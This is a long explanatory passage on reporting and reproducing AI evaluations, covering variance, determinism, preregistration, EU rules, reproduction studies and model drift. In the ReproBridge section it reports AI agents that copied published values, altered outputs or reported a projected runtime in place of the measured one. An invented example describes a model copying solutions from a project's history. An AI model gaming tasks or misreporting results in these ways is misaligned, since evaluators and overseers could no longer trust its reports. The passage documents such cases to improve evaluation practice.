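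The Princeton researchers want the final version to require more information about reliability. They tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task, and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. They call these findings preliminary because they used a small number of benchmarks. Suppose two agents each complete 70 per cent of their tasks. One always fails the same 30 per cent, so a company can avoid giving it those tasks. The other fails on different tasks each time, so the company can't tell which results to check. Because their averages are the same, a report needs to include the variation for each task to show this difference. The researchers also recommend stating whether a person will supervise the system in use, since 90 per cent accuracy may be enough for an assistant but too little for an agent working alone.

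Not everything in a full report can be public. ISED distinguishes between the general public, trusted bodies such as government institutes, and the developer, who may need details of a weakness to fix it. An evaluator that withholds a dangerous test set can still describe how it built and validated the questions and write harmless examples of the same type.

### What public reports leave out

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, measured how much of this information accompanies published scores. Their system draws its results from the Every Eval Ever database and joins them to descriptions of the benchmarks and models. It covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. (The abstract gives 101,843 and the main text 101,955.)

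The main finding is based on combinations of one model, one benchmark and one exact measure, such as accuracy on the algebra questions of a mathematics test. For each of the 50,461 combinations, the system checked whether the record included the temperature and the maximum output length. For tests of agents, it also checked for the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. At least one required field was empty in 48,698 cases, or 96.5 per cent. The maximum output length was missing from 95.6 per cent and the temperature from 93.9 per cent. Every agent test lacked the evaluation plan and the limits on the run.

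This was an undemanding check that did not cover the random seed or the hardware, so some of the remaining 3.5 per cent of results may also be impossible to re-run. But the 96.5 per cent figure may overstate the problem, because the system looks for settings in the database, much of which comes from leaderboards and community contributions. If a developer gave the temperature in an appendix and nobody copied it into the database, the system counted it as missing. The figure is therefore best understood as the share of results that a reader could not re-run from the database alone.

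The researchers compared developers with third parties on the 180 pairs of model and benchmark for which both had reported results. On average, the developers' records had 0.0 per cent of the basic reproducibility fields filled in, and the third parties' records had 16.6 per cent. Using the same pairs rules out the choice of models or benchmarks as the cause of the gap. But 180 pairs are a small part of the collection, and the two kinds of results may have reached it by different routes. A score copied from a launch announcement comes without settings, while a log from a standard harness usually contains them. The gap may therefore partly reflect how the parties publish rather than what they are willing to disclose. A developer could close much of it by releasing its logs, or just the settings, in a standard format.

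Only one party had reported a result for 98.2 per cent of 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark, so readers rarely have a second score to compare. That party could be the developer or a third party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the system's 5 per cent threshold in 94 of 181 groups. The threshold does not account for chance, so scores on a test as variable as LiveMCPBench would often exceed it even if nobody had made an error.

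The median benchmark had only 10.7 per cent of the 28 documentation fields filled in, but this figure needs more caution. Many of the fields come from automatically generated benchmark descriptions, which the researchers had matched to only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. For the other two-thirds, those fields would be empty even if the original paper documented the benchmark well.

The live website has since changed. In a copy from 11 November 2026, the EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards* covered 134,652 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, and 78 per cent lacked at least one setup item. The most common omissions were still the output length (77 per cent) and the decoding settings (76 per cent). Third parties had supplied 92 per cent of the combinations. The drop from 96.5 to 78 per cent in a few months does not show that reporting improved. The collection had more than doubled,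 and the site words its measure differently, so new sources with better records could account for the whole drop. Anyone quoting either figure should give its date and the number of results behind it.

### Selective reporting

A report can describe one run accurately and still mislead if the evaluator chose that run from many. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues list other forms of the same problem. A developer may publish only the benchmarks on which its model does well, compare it only with weaker models, or pick the most flattering measure after seeing the data. They found that recent reports from the largest developers give very little information about why the developer chose its benchmarks or whether it ran others and left them out. The most common justification was that a benchmark is popular.

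*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by researchers from Cohere Labs, Princeton, Stanford and elsewhere, examined this problem on Chatbot Arena, the site where Meta had entered its experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick. The researchers found that a handful of companies could test many private variants of a model and withhold the results they did not like. In the most extreme case, they identified 27 private variants from Meta before the Llama 4 release. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, which could help them tune their models to its voters' preferences. Cohere competes on the same leaderboard, so some of the researchers had an interest in the findings.

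LMArena, which runs the site, disputed several of the paper's figures and its main conclusion. It said that testing before release helps developers find the version people prefer, and that all developers can do it. It does not think a company treats others unfairly by submitting more models.

Both sides have a point, because choosing the highest-rated of many variants favours both better variants and those that had lucky votes. Users benefit if the developer releases a better variant. But suppose 27 variants are equally good and each has a rating with a standard error of 10 points. The highest rating will on average be about 20 points above that variant's true level, by chance alone. This chance advantage shrinks if voting continues on the released model and the new votes count. It is largest at launch, when most people read the score. A report should say how many variants the developer tried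 so that readers can allow for it.

Preregistration addresses the problem by fixing the plan before anyone sees the results. Medicine has long required it for clinical trials, where companies had an incentive to bury evidence that a drug was ineffective. PREP-Eval adapts it to AI in six phases:

1. Set the purpose of the evaluation and what would count as success.
2. Choose the methods and specify the analysis.
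3. Write a project plan and register it with a time stamp.
4. Run a pilot, then collect the data.
5. Carry out the planned analysis and examine unexpected results.
6. Draw conclusions, explain every departure from the plan, and register the final report.

The registration in phase 3 can be visible only to a review board or another trusted party, which matters for tests of dangerous abilities because the plan itself may be sensitive. For an ordinary benchmark, the plan would list the versions of the model and tasks, the harness, the budget, the number of runs and the main measure. It should also include rules for counting refusals, crashes and suspected cheating, since these decisions can move a score by several points if the evaluator makes them knowing how they will affect it.

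Evaluators may still change the plan. If a provider withdraws an endpoint halfway through a test, they can finish on another and explain the change in the final report. They can also explore patterns that nobody predicted, as long as they label these results as exploratory. Zhu and Zhang's failed study of rankings shows the benefit of planning in advance. They fixed their pass marks beforehand, so readers can be confident that the study failed by its own standard.

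The main weakness of preregistration is that an evaluator could run the test secretly, see the result and then register a plan that fits it. This is easier in AI than in medicine, because a benchmark may take only an afternoon and needs no patients or hospitals. Carro and colleagues suggest that public registration with feedback discourages this, since a reviewer may ask for changes to the plan that the hidden results no longer match. A third party that holds the test until the plan is registered would offer stronger protection, as would the provider's record of calls to the model. Few evaluators seem to preregister. In the Evaluation Cards audit, the field for a link to a preregistered plan was empty for every benchmark, although few of the sources would have had a place to enter one.

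### What the EU Code of Practice requires

Two of PREP-Eval's ten authors work at the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most advanced models under the EU's AI Act. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to meet their duties under the Act. Its Safety and Security chapter, which covers evaluations, applies only to models with "systemic risk", whose failures or misuse could cause large-scale harm.

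| Subject | What a signatory undertakes to do | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Conduct its risk evaluations with scientific rigour, including internal validity, external validity and reproducibility | The AI Office, through the developer's reports |
| Model Report | Describe its evaluations and their results, with random samples of inputs and outputs | The AI Office, normally before the model goes on the EU market |
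| Further documentation | Keep detailed descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards | The AI Office, on request |
| Retention | Keep that documentation for at least ten years after the model goes on the market | The AI Office, on request |
| Public summary | Publish a shortened Model Report where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, without sensitive details | Anyone |
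| Outside evaluators | Use qualified independent evaluators besides its own staff, and give them adequate access | The evaluators and the AI Office |

A developer is exempt from the duty to use outside evaluators if it can show that the model is similarly safe to one that has already gone through the process, or if it looked early for qualified evaluators and found none.

The random samples are useful because they let officials compare the developer's description of a test with what the model actually received and wrote. A few samples are enough to show that a test looks nothing like its description, but the AI Office would have to request many more to recompute a score.

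People outside the AI Office will find it hard to verify that a developer has met the reproducibility requirement. The Code does not give researchers or customers the right to see the settings, logs or item-level results. A developer could meet the requirement in full through records that only the AI Office may examine, and its public summary could still look like the records in the Evaluation Cards audit. Businesses that build on a model should get somewhat more, because the separate Transparency chapter requires developers to give them information about the model's capabilities and limits, but this is still much less than the logs would provide.

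Signing the Code is voluntary. The duties in the AI Act apply to developers whether they sign or not, and those that don't sign have to demonstrate compliance by other means. A signatory can use the Code as evidence of compliance until the EU has a formal technical standard, but signing does not create the legal presumption of compliance that following such a standard would. The duties began to apply in August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

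### Rewriting a bare claim

Suppose a launch announcement contains the sentence "Model A scored 84% on RepairSet." The details in the following version are invented, but an evaluator with proper records could write one like it in an hour.

> The Elm Institute estimated how often Model A can repair faults in software projects it has not seen. The developer paid for the test and had no say over publication. From 14 to 18 September 2026, the institute tested the version model-a-2026-06-11 through the developer's own endpoint. The model ran at high reasoning effort with a terminal and a code editor, no internet access, and the developer's safety filters on. It had one attempt at each of the 250 private tasks in RepairSet 2.1.0. Each attempt had a limit of 2 million tokens and cost $3.10 on average. The institute had tuned its harness, version 1.4, on 40 other tasks with advice from the developer.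 Model A passed 210 tasks, or 84.0 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 79 to 88 per cent for similar tasks. Of the 40 failures, 21 were wrong repairs, nine ran out of tokens, six were refusals, and four were apparent successes that reviewers rejected because the model had copied the solution from the project's history. The institute registered its plan on 1 September and ran the final test once. The score for each task is public. Auditors may read the transcripts under a confidentiality agreement, and the institute has published a hash of the complete log.

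A reader who disagrees with one of the institute's decisions can now recalculate the score. Accepting the four copied solutions would give 214 passes, or 85.6 per cent. Leaving the six refusals out of the total would give 210 of 244, or 86.1 per cent. If every attempt that ran out of tokens had succeeded with a larger budget, the score would have been 87.6 per cent, so the token limit lowered the score by at most 3.6 points.

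The details also rule out some uses of the result. The institute tuned its harness for Model A with the developer's help, so the 84 per cent should not be ranked against results for models that didn't get such help. A company whose engineers would let the model search the internet would be using a different system and would need another test. A reader who distrusts a test that the developer paid for can seek a second one, and has the version numbers needed to set it up.

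If an announcement has no room for a whole paragraph, one sentence can still give the most important facts: "In a test by the Elm Institute, paid for by the developer, Model A repaired 84 per cent of 250 private software faults (95 per cent interval 79 to 88), with one attempt and up to 2 million tokens per fault." The rest can go in a linked report, provided the link leads to a fixed version.

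## Re-running an evaluation and judging whether two results agree

A second laboratory that wants to check a published score can save money by starting with the cheapest checks:

1. Recompute the score from the original logs. If the total comes out differently, the scorer or the records are at fault, and new runs can wait until someone has found the error.
2. Re-run a small subset of perhaps 25 tasks. Compare the prompts, the model name that the endpoint returns, the reasons for stopping and the extracted answers with the original log.
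3. Re-run the whole evaluation, several times if the budget allows, without adjusting any setting after seeing the scores.
4. If a gap remains, change one factor at a time until it closes.

The 25-task subset is too small to confirm the score. If a model passes about 70 per cent of tasks, its score on the subset has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. But running the subset costs only a few dollars and can reveal a serious fault, such as a stop signal that leaves the answers empty.

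In the fourth step, the laboratories should start with the scorer, because each can apply its own scorer to the other's stored outputs without querying the model. In an invented example, the first laboratory reports 71 per cent and the second gets about 66. The second then adopts the first's settings one by one and averages five runs each time.

| Second laboratory's setup | Average score |
|---|---|
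| Its own settings | 66.1% |
| With the first laboratory's judge | 66.9% |
| With that judge and the first laboratory's token limit | 70.5% |
| With that judge, that limit and the first laboratory's provider | 70.8% |

The token limit accounts for most of the gap. The change of provider moved the average by only 0.3 points, too little to distinguish from chance with five runs. One factor's effect may also depend on the others, as METR found when its new harness lowered o3's time horizon on the old tasks and slightly raised it on the new ones. The first laboratory should therefore try the second's token limit in its own setup and check whether the score drops by a similar amount.

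Item-level records make it faster to find out why two results differ. If the second laboratory's run hit the token limit on 20 of the tasks that only the first laboratory's run passed, that limit is the obvious factor to test first.

### Why identical runs give different results

| Source of variation | What differs between runs | How to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The model draws each token partly at random | Repeat the run with the same settings |
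| Batch-dependent arithmetic | Other requests change the batch size, and with it the rounding | Repeat requests at temperature 0 on an idle server and on a busy one |
| Inference engine | The programs that run the weights use different kernels and defaults | Run the same weights and prompts in two engines |
| Provider | Hosts use different precision, limits and software | Send the same requests to two hosts on the same day |
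| Judge model | The judge marks the same answer differently | Score fixed outputs several times |
| Environment | Tools, websites and servers fail, slow down or change | Replay a known correct solution and check that it always passes |

Small differences grow when an agent takes many steps. A coding agent that words its first search differently may open a different file and produce a different repair. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two harnesses, for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026). Scores from single runs of the same system differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), which summarises the experiment, notes that the runs diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens.

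Results for single tasks can vary far more than the total. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, describes an agent that scored 0 in one attempt at a task and 0.679 in another. The testers had reset the software to the same state before each attempt, so a changed starting point was not the cause. In other tests, the testers have less control over the environment. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists sources of variation such as tool errors, delays, request rate limits, and different versions of the servers that supply an agent's tools.

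Judges add variation of their own. For *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images and tools, researchers scored fixed records of two models three times each. The standard deviations were 0.95 and 0.79 points. Across three complete runs, the standard deviation was 1.21 points for a GPT-5.4 agent and 0.70 for a Kimi 2.6 agent, so much of the variation on this test may come from the judge. But three runs are too few for a precise estimate. For Kimi, the judge alone appeared to vary more than the complete runs, even though those presumably included the judge's variation.

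### Variation at temperature zero

A model can produce different texts from the same prompt even at temperature 0, where it always takes the most probable token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) describes sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature 0 and generating 1,000 tokens each time. The 1,000 completions included 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the model gave Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

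A user can get different answers to the same request because the server processes it in a batch with other requests. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and it changes how the kernels split their sums. The server would give the same answers again if it received exactly the same set of requests, but a user controls only one of them. Many programmers had blamed the parallel units of a GPU, which can finish in an unpredictable order and so change the order of additions. The researchers found that this is not the main cause, and that multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same numbers every time.

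Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the kernels for the three operations that add up long lists of numbers, so that the order of additions no longer depends on the batch. One of these operations is attention, in which the model combines information from earlier tokens. An ordinary kernel might split 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250 on an idle GPU and divide them differently on a busy one. The new kernel always cuts pieces of 256 tokens, with 232 left over. With the new kernels, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical.

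### What deterministic inference fixes and what it costs

With deterministic inference, the same request to the same model always produces the same output, whatever else the server is doing. If two runs differ, an evaluator can rule out arithmetic as the cause, which makes faults in the harness much easier to find. An auditor with the same setup can also repeat a random sample of requests and expect exact matches.

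The kernels alone don't guarantee the same result. *Vosti* (2026) points out that what a kernel receives can also depend on how the engine divides a long prompt and whether it reuses or recomputes stored results. Thinking Machines Lab's kernels may also give different results on another GPU or with another version of PyTorch.

The slowdown from deterministic inference depends heavily on the method and the workload. In Thinking Machines Lab's test with a small model, the standard vLLM engine took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short texts. The lab's first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42, about 60 per cent longer than the standard engine. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode that the developers of another engine, SGLang, built on this work within two weeks.

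A commercial provider has a further reason not to offer such a mode, which is that one customer's deterministic request can slow everyone else's. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test with 11 simultaneous requests, only one of which needed deterministic output. The server had to put the whole batch through the slower kernels, and its total output fell by 56 per cent. An evaluator with a private server does not have this problem, because all its requests can be deterministic.

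Newer methods may add less overhead. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the fast kernels but pads the batches to control their size. It reports 15 to 324 per cent more throughput than batch-invariant inference, and works best when many requests run at once and all need deterministic output, as in a large evaluation. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that its deterministic system adds only about 1.8 per cent to response time on fixed hardware and software. These figures come from the systems' own developers, who used different models and baselines, so the figures do not show which method adds the least overhead.

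A deterministic test can make a score look more precise than it is. Ten runs would produce the same score, but a slightly different prompt might produce another. Researchers at Princeton University found that agents often cope with server errors yet fail when someone rewords an instruction. To estimate average performance, an evaluator still has to vary the random seed, and preferably the wording. Deterministic inference also doesn't remove variation caused by a website that changes between runs or a judge that runs on someone else's server.

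### Two scores on the same 500 tasks

The standard error of a score *p* on *n* tasks is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Suppose two laboratories test the same model on the same 500 tasks and get 71 and 66 per cent. The standard errors are 2.03 and 2.12 points. If the results were independent, the standard error of the gap would be √(2.03² + 2.12²), or 2.93 points, and the 5-point gap would be about 1.7 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about 9 per cent of the time, so by the usual 5 per cent standard the laboratories have not shown a real difference.

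The item-level records allow a better test:

| | Second laboratory: pass | Second laboratory: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First laboratory: pass | 295 | 60 | 355 |
| First laboratory: fail | 35 | 110 | 145 |
| Total | 330 | 170 | 500 |

The laboratories got the same result on 405 tasks, so the gap between them comes entirely from the other 95. Under McNemar's test, if neither setup has an advantage, each of those 95 tasks is equally likely to favour either laboratory. The first laboratory did better on 60 and the second on 35, a lead of 25 tasks with a standard error of √95, or about 9.7. The lead is therefore about 2.6 standard errors, and a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 1 per cent of the time.

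The two calculations differ because the first allows for the chance that one laboratory drew an easier set of tasks. Both laboratories used the same set, so this cannot explain the gap between their scores. If their results had been independent, they would have disagreed on about 216 tasks, and 25/√216 is 1.7, which matches the first calculation. They disagreed on only 95 because tasks that were hard in one laboratory's run were usually hard in the other's.

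A reader who has only the two totals cannot do the paired test. Scores of 71 and 66 per cent are compatible with anywhere from 25 to 315 disagreements, so the gap could be as large as 5.0 standard errors or as small as 1.4.

The first calculation would not have shown that the results agree, either. Its 95 per cent interval for the true gap runs from about −1 to 11 points, so the gap could still be large. A laboratory that wants to claim agreement should decide beforehand how large a gap it would accept, say 3 points, and then show that the whole interval lies within that margin.

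### Why repeated runs matter

The paired test suggests that the setups differ, but one run from each laboratory gives little evidence of how. If the first laboratory repeated its own run and 80 tasks changed between pass and fail, most of the 95 disagreements would be ordinary variation between runs, although their uneven split would still need an explanation. If only ten tasks changed, most of the disagreements would have a lasting cause, which the transcripts would probably reveal.

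Repeating the evaluation also guards against a weakness of the statistical test, which assumes that chance affects each task separately. If the second laboratory's server was overloaded for an hour and 25 attempts timed out, that one event could account for the whole gap.

Two faithful runs of the same evaluation may disagree on many tasks. If a model passes a task with probability *p*, two runs agree on that task with probability p² + (1 − p)². For a model that passes every task with probability 0.7, the runs would agree on only 58 per cent of tasks. They would agree on every task if the model always failed the same ones and passed the rest. Agreement on single tasks is therefore hard to judge without knowing how much the model's results normally vary between runs.

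A standard formula gives the number of runs needed to compare two systems on a fixed set of tasks:

runs of each system ≈ 15.7 × (σ/δ)²

σ is the standard deviation of the score between runs, and δ is the smallest gap the evaluator wants to detect. The factor 15.7 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap of that size at the 5 per cent significance level. With a σ of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point gap takes about nine runs of each system, and detecting a 1-point gap takes about 36. Bjarnason and colleagues reach the same numbers for coding agents. On LiveMCPBench, where the standard deviation was 5.4 points, detecting even a 5-point gap would take about 19 runs of each system. Extra runs reduce uncertainty about the score on those tasks, but they don't make the tasks more representative of real work.

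If the original evaluator has published several runs, a second party can check whether one new score fits among them. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBridge*, describe a new score as

Y = μ + D + ε

where μ is the average that faithful runs would give, D is the shift caused by departing from the intended procedure, and ε is random variation. Averaging many runs reduces the effect of ε but leaves D untouched. With five reference runs, their interval for a new score is the average plus or minus about three standard deviations, or 1 per cent of the average if that is larger. Suppose the five runs scored 69, 70, 71, 72 and 73 per cent. The interval would run from 66.2 to 75.8, so a new score of 66 would fall just outside it. With only two reference runs, the margin under the same method would be more than 15 standard deviations, which would be almost useless.

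### How often published results reproduce

Many attempts to re-run an evaluation fail before there are any numbers to compare. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 papers from two 2024 software-engineering conferences. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of those appeared to come with complete code and data. Only five were complete enough to run, and some of the five needed repairs first. The researchers repeated parts of each of these studies up to 30 times, or until the cost reached $500, and checked whether the published figures fell within the middle 95 per cent of the new results.

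| What the original study tested | Result of repeating it |
|---|---|
| Translating programs between languages | Published success rate of 79.9 per cent from Python, against 45.6 to 55.3 in the new runs |
| Summarising code | No published figure inside the new range |
| Writing patterns for text searches | 5 of 26 figures inside the range, with similar trends |
| Finding security flaws | About two-thirds of figures inside the range |
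| Parsing computer logs | 25 of 32 figures inside the range |

The researchers count the last two studies as partly reproduced and the first three as not reproduced. In the third study, 21 of the 26 figures fell outside a 95 per cent range. Chance does not explain this, since it would put only one or two outside. In the second study, the comparison between methods changed as well as the scores. The paper's proposed method had beaten a simpler one, but in the new runs it did worse than the simpler one for two of three programming languages.

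A published figure that falls inside the range of re-run results can also be weak evidence of agreement when the range is wide. In the study of security flaws, precision under one configuration ranged from 50 to 82 per cent across 30 runs. The published value of 75.2 per cent therefore counts as reproduced, but almost any other plausible value would have counted too.

The failures do not show that the original figures were wrong. The translation paper had named its model only as "GPT-4", so Angermeir and colleagues had to choose a dated version, and they also had to rebuild the software that ran the translated programs. Either could have contributed to the gap of more than 24 points. Of the 85 papers, 35 provided no code or data, and another 15 provided material too incomplete to recover. Only 29 gave the temperature, and eight did not say which model they had used. A conference badge for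 reusable material was not a reliable guide either, since about half the papers with one did not meet its requirements a year later.

In ReproBridge, Wang and colleagues had more success with 36 machine-learning papers from 2026. Five people independently re-ran the main experiments, and 1,029 of the 1,463 published measurements (70.3 per cent) fell within the interval around their results. For another 12.5 per cent, the code ran but gave incompatible numbers. A further 12.7 per cent failed because of missing files or broken code, and 4.4 per cent needed restricted access or too much computing. The earlier study examined papers that depended on closed models, whereas ReproBridge excluded them and covered only papers with public code, so the two studies do not show that research practice improved between 2024 and 2026.

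A second experiment in ReproBridge measured how much missing instructions matter. An AI agent worked through each paper and produced a package of repaired code, an installation procedure, scripts to start the experiments and a written guide. Other agents then attempted the 1,029 measurements with either the original code or this package. Their average success rate was 76.4 per cent with the original code and 92.6 per cent with the package, and the gap between the best and worst of the four models shrank from 21.6 to 3.9 percentage points. With the original code, success depended much more on the agent's ability to fill in missing details. These rates apply only to measurements that people had already reproduced.

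A comparison of HELM's official records with new local runs showed unexplained differences, even though scoring was automatic and the test code was public. In three of the 42 pairs of model and benchmark, the official and local runs used different test items, so their results could not be compared. On a factual test called WikiFact, about 92 per cent of the item scores matched, which is plausible for two faithful runs because the test used a temperature of 1.0. On other tests, some answers differed even though the items matched and the temperature was 0. The records did not contain enough detail to distinguish between numerical precision, the tokenizer and the serving software as possible causes.

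### Matching numbers and unsupported conclusions

A matching number does not prove that anyone carried out the experiment. In ReproBridge's first round, an automated auditor rejected 330 (9.5 per cent) of 3,473 matching results that agents had obtained from the original code. It looked for agents that had copied a published value, altered an output or measured something else. One agent measured 32.5 seconds but reported a projected 206 seconds. Two people checked 818 outcomes from eight papers and found 39 invalid, 31 of which the auditor had caught. Anyone who accepts a reproduction should therefore ask for its logs, just as they should for an original result.

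Conclusions can also fail to hold up even when the scores behind them do. Sarkar ranked eight models by how consistently they extracted the structure of prompts, and later audited seven claims and assumptions behind the study. Only the claim that gpt-oss:120b was the least consistent model remained strongly supported. When Sarkar repeatedly re-ranked the models on random selections of the prompts, gpt-oss:120b stayed last in 99 per cent of the rankings. The top model stayed first in only 68 per cent, and its score rested on three prompts.

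The results also depended on choices in the analysis. Sarkar had measured some models on the same prompts more than once and had to decide which measurements to use. Using another reasonable rule changed the results of four of the eight models and moved the share of perfectly consistent results by 7 percentage points. The audit also led Sarkar to withdraw a claim that models from DeepSeek and Zhipu were inaccessible. The most likely explanation for the error was that the test program recorded any answer that took more than 60 seconds as a connection failure, though Sarkar could not confirm this. Most of the audit used stored outputs and needed no new runs.

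### Reflection 70B

In September 2024, Matt Shumer, the head of the start-up HyperWrite, released Reflection 70B, a modified version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. He called it the best open model in the world and published benchmark scores that rivalled those of leading closed models. Within days, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, said it could not reproduce the scores and that the released weights performed worse than Meta's original model.

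Shumer said that something had gone wrong when he uploaded the weights, and gave testers access to a private endpoint. Artificial Analysis got better results there, though still below the claimed level, and said it could not verify which model it was testing. Some users suspected that the endpoint was passing their questions to Anthropic's Claude. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data, denied this.

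In October, Chaudhary published an account of the release, along with weights, training data and evaluation code. He reported that most scores were close to the originals, but that a bug in the evaluation code had inflated two mathematics results. The corrected score on one of these tests, MATH, was about 70 per cent, not 79. If the developers had published the model's output for each test item at launch, outsiders could have found this error by recomputing the score. The good results from the private endpoint could not show whether the downloadable model would achieve the reported scores, because nobody outside could confirm that the endpoint ran those weights.

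### Reporting a failed reproduction

"Failed to reproduce" can mean that the code would not start, that the model was no longer available, or that 30 complete runs gave a lower score. Only the last is evidence against the original score, and even then a difference in setup may explain the gap. A fair report states which check the second party attempted, lists every known difference from the original, and gives the number of runs and the uncertainty. The second party should also publish its logs, since it may have made a mistake itself.

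Evaluators disagree about whether to ask the original team for help. Angermeir and colleagues did not contact the original teams, because help could have biased their reproduction attempts. This approach shows what an outsider can do with the published material, but a missing file then counts as a failure even if an email might have recovered it. A second party can make its first attempt alone, record the result, then ask for help and report both outcomes. The original team should also have time to reply before publication.

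For the two laboratories with 71 and 66 per cent, a fair statement might read:

> We re-ran the evaluation once on the same 500 tasks and got 66 per cent, compared with the published 71. A paired test suggests that the difference is larger than chance would explain. We used the same model version and judge but a different provider, and the original report did not state its token limit. We have not established whether the provider or the token limit caused the gap. The original team has seen our logs and is repeating the run with our token limit.

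If the new run shows that the token limit caused the gap, the second laboratory should add this to its statement. Both scores can then remain, each listed with its token limit.

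## When a hosted model changes or is withdrawn

A second laboratory can re-run an evaluation only while the provider still offers the model and runs it in much the same way. In version drift, the provider keeps the same model behind an identifier but changes how it runs, for instance by adding a safety filter, changing a default setting or moving to other hardware. In product drift, the provider replaces the model behind a name, redirects requests to a successor or shuts the model down.

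Providers do not announce every change to a hosted model. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) gives documented examples of two kinds of drift. On 1 July 2026, Anthropic returned its model Fable 5 to service with a new safety filter and unchanged weights, which is version drift. On 8 October, Google stated in its changelog that requests for gemini-3.7-flash now go to the newer gemini-3.8-flash, which is product drift.

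### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) was the first well-known measurement of changes in a hosted model. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same mathematics problems, coding tasks, sensitive questions and other tests. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 per cent, while GPT-3.5 became much better at the same task. Chance does not explain changes of that size. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that the study also measured how often a single version gave a different answer when asked again, and found rates of 2.8 and 7.0 per cent.

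Critics later pointed out that part of the change was in the format of the answers. For example, GPT-4 made more formatting mistakes in code in June than in March. Stray characters around a program can stop it from running even if the code itself is correct. This would have been a problem for a company whose software ran the output directly, but it does not necessarily mean the model had become worse at programming.

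*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that the March and June versions were also openly different releases. The study comparing them is therefore evidence of product drift, but it does not show whether a snapshot with a fixed identifier also changes.

### Three audits in thirteen months

Employers in New York City who use AI tools in hiring must commission an independent bias audit, which they can rely on for up to a year. Facchini examined whether such an audit would still describe the model at the end of that year. In the test, a model played a venture capital fund, read a start-up's pitch and a founder's profile, and decided whether to invest and how much. The founder's name signalled gender and origin, and the founder's university was either elite (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or a less prestigious one in the same country.

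Each model judged 216 founder profiles 25 times per pitch, which makes 5,400 calls per model and pitch. The first audit, on 14 September 2025, covered four models with one pitch. The second, exactly a year later, covered six models with the same pitch, and the third, in October 2026, covered six models with six pitches. Together they took 248,400 calls. By the second audit, only one of the four original models was still available in the same way.

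| Model audited in September 2025 | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | Still available in October 2026, with shutdown set for 14 January 2027 |
| Google's gemini-2.0-flash | Google shut it down on 1 June 2026 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, hosted by Together AI | Together AI removed it from its pay-per-call service on 14 May 2026 |
| Mistral's mistral-large-2411 | Mistral retired it on 31 May 2026 |

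Every model showed a bias towards founders from elite universities, who received more money in all 16 runs with the original pitch. The advantage ranged from 0.17 to 0.88 in Cohen's d, which is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Across the six pitches of the last audit, it was statistically significant in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch, and all three exceptions came from OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol. Facchini chose this bias because it was large enough to follow over time, and doesn't claim that favouring elite graduates is unfair.

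For gpt-4.1, the elite advantage fell within a year from 0.47 to 0.37, or from about 17,000 to 13,000 euros per founder. An advantage for French names over White American ones fell from 0.30 to zero. A joint test of all nine measured effects indicates that the pattern changed (p = 0.005), but the evidence for any single change is weaker. Calls that use the same founder name are not independent, so Facchini also ran the tests with the 36 names as the units. No single change was then significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

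The successor models were still biased, but the bias sometimes took a different form. With DeepSeek's older model, the funding rate for elite founders was 7 percentage points higher than for the others, and funded elite founders received about 30,400 euros more than other funded founders. With the newer model, the gap in the funding rate was 33 points, but the gap in the amount was only 9,400 euros. An auditor who measured only the amounts funded founders received would have concluded that the bias had shrunk.

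The study's main weakness is that its evidence of a model changing while its identifier stayed the same comes from only one model. In 2025, Facchini's software did not store the model name that the endpoint returned. Billing records support the identity of the other three original models, but none survive for gpt-4.1, so the only evidence of its identity in the first audit is the code that sent the requests. However, the 2025 and 2026 prompt files are identical, which rules out a change in the questions.

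Facchini repeated each model only once after a short interval, so it is also hard to tell how much of the change is ordinary variation between runs. In the five weeks between the last two audits, the elite advantage in gpt-4.1 rose only from 0.37 to 0.38. In Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 it rose from 0.71 to 0.88 over the same period, a larger change than gpt-4.1 showed in a year. Either a hosted model can drift within weeks, or single runs of this test vary more than the gpt-4.1 figures suggest. Facchini also developed the hypotheses about drift after collecting data for the first two audits, which makes those results less convincing than those of a planned test.

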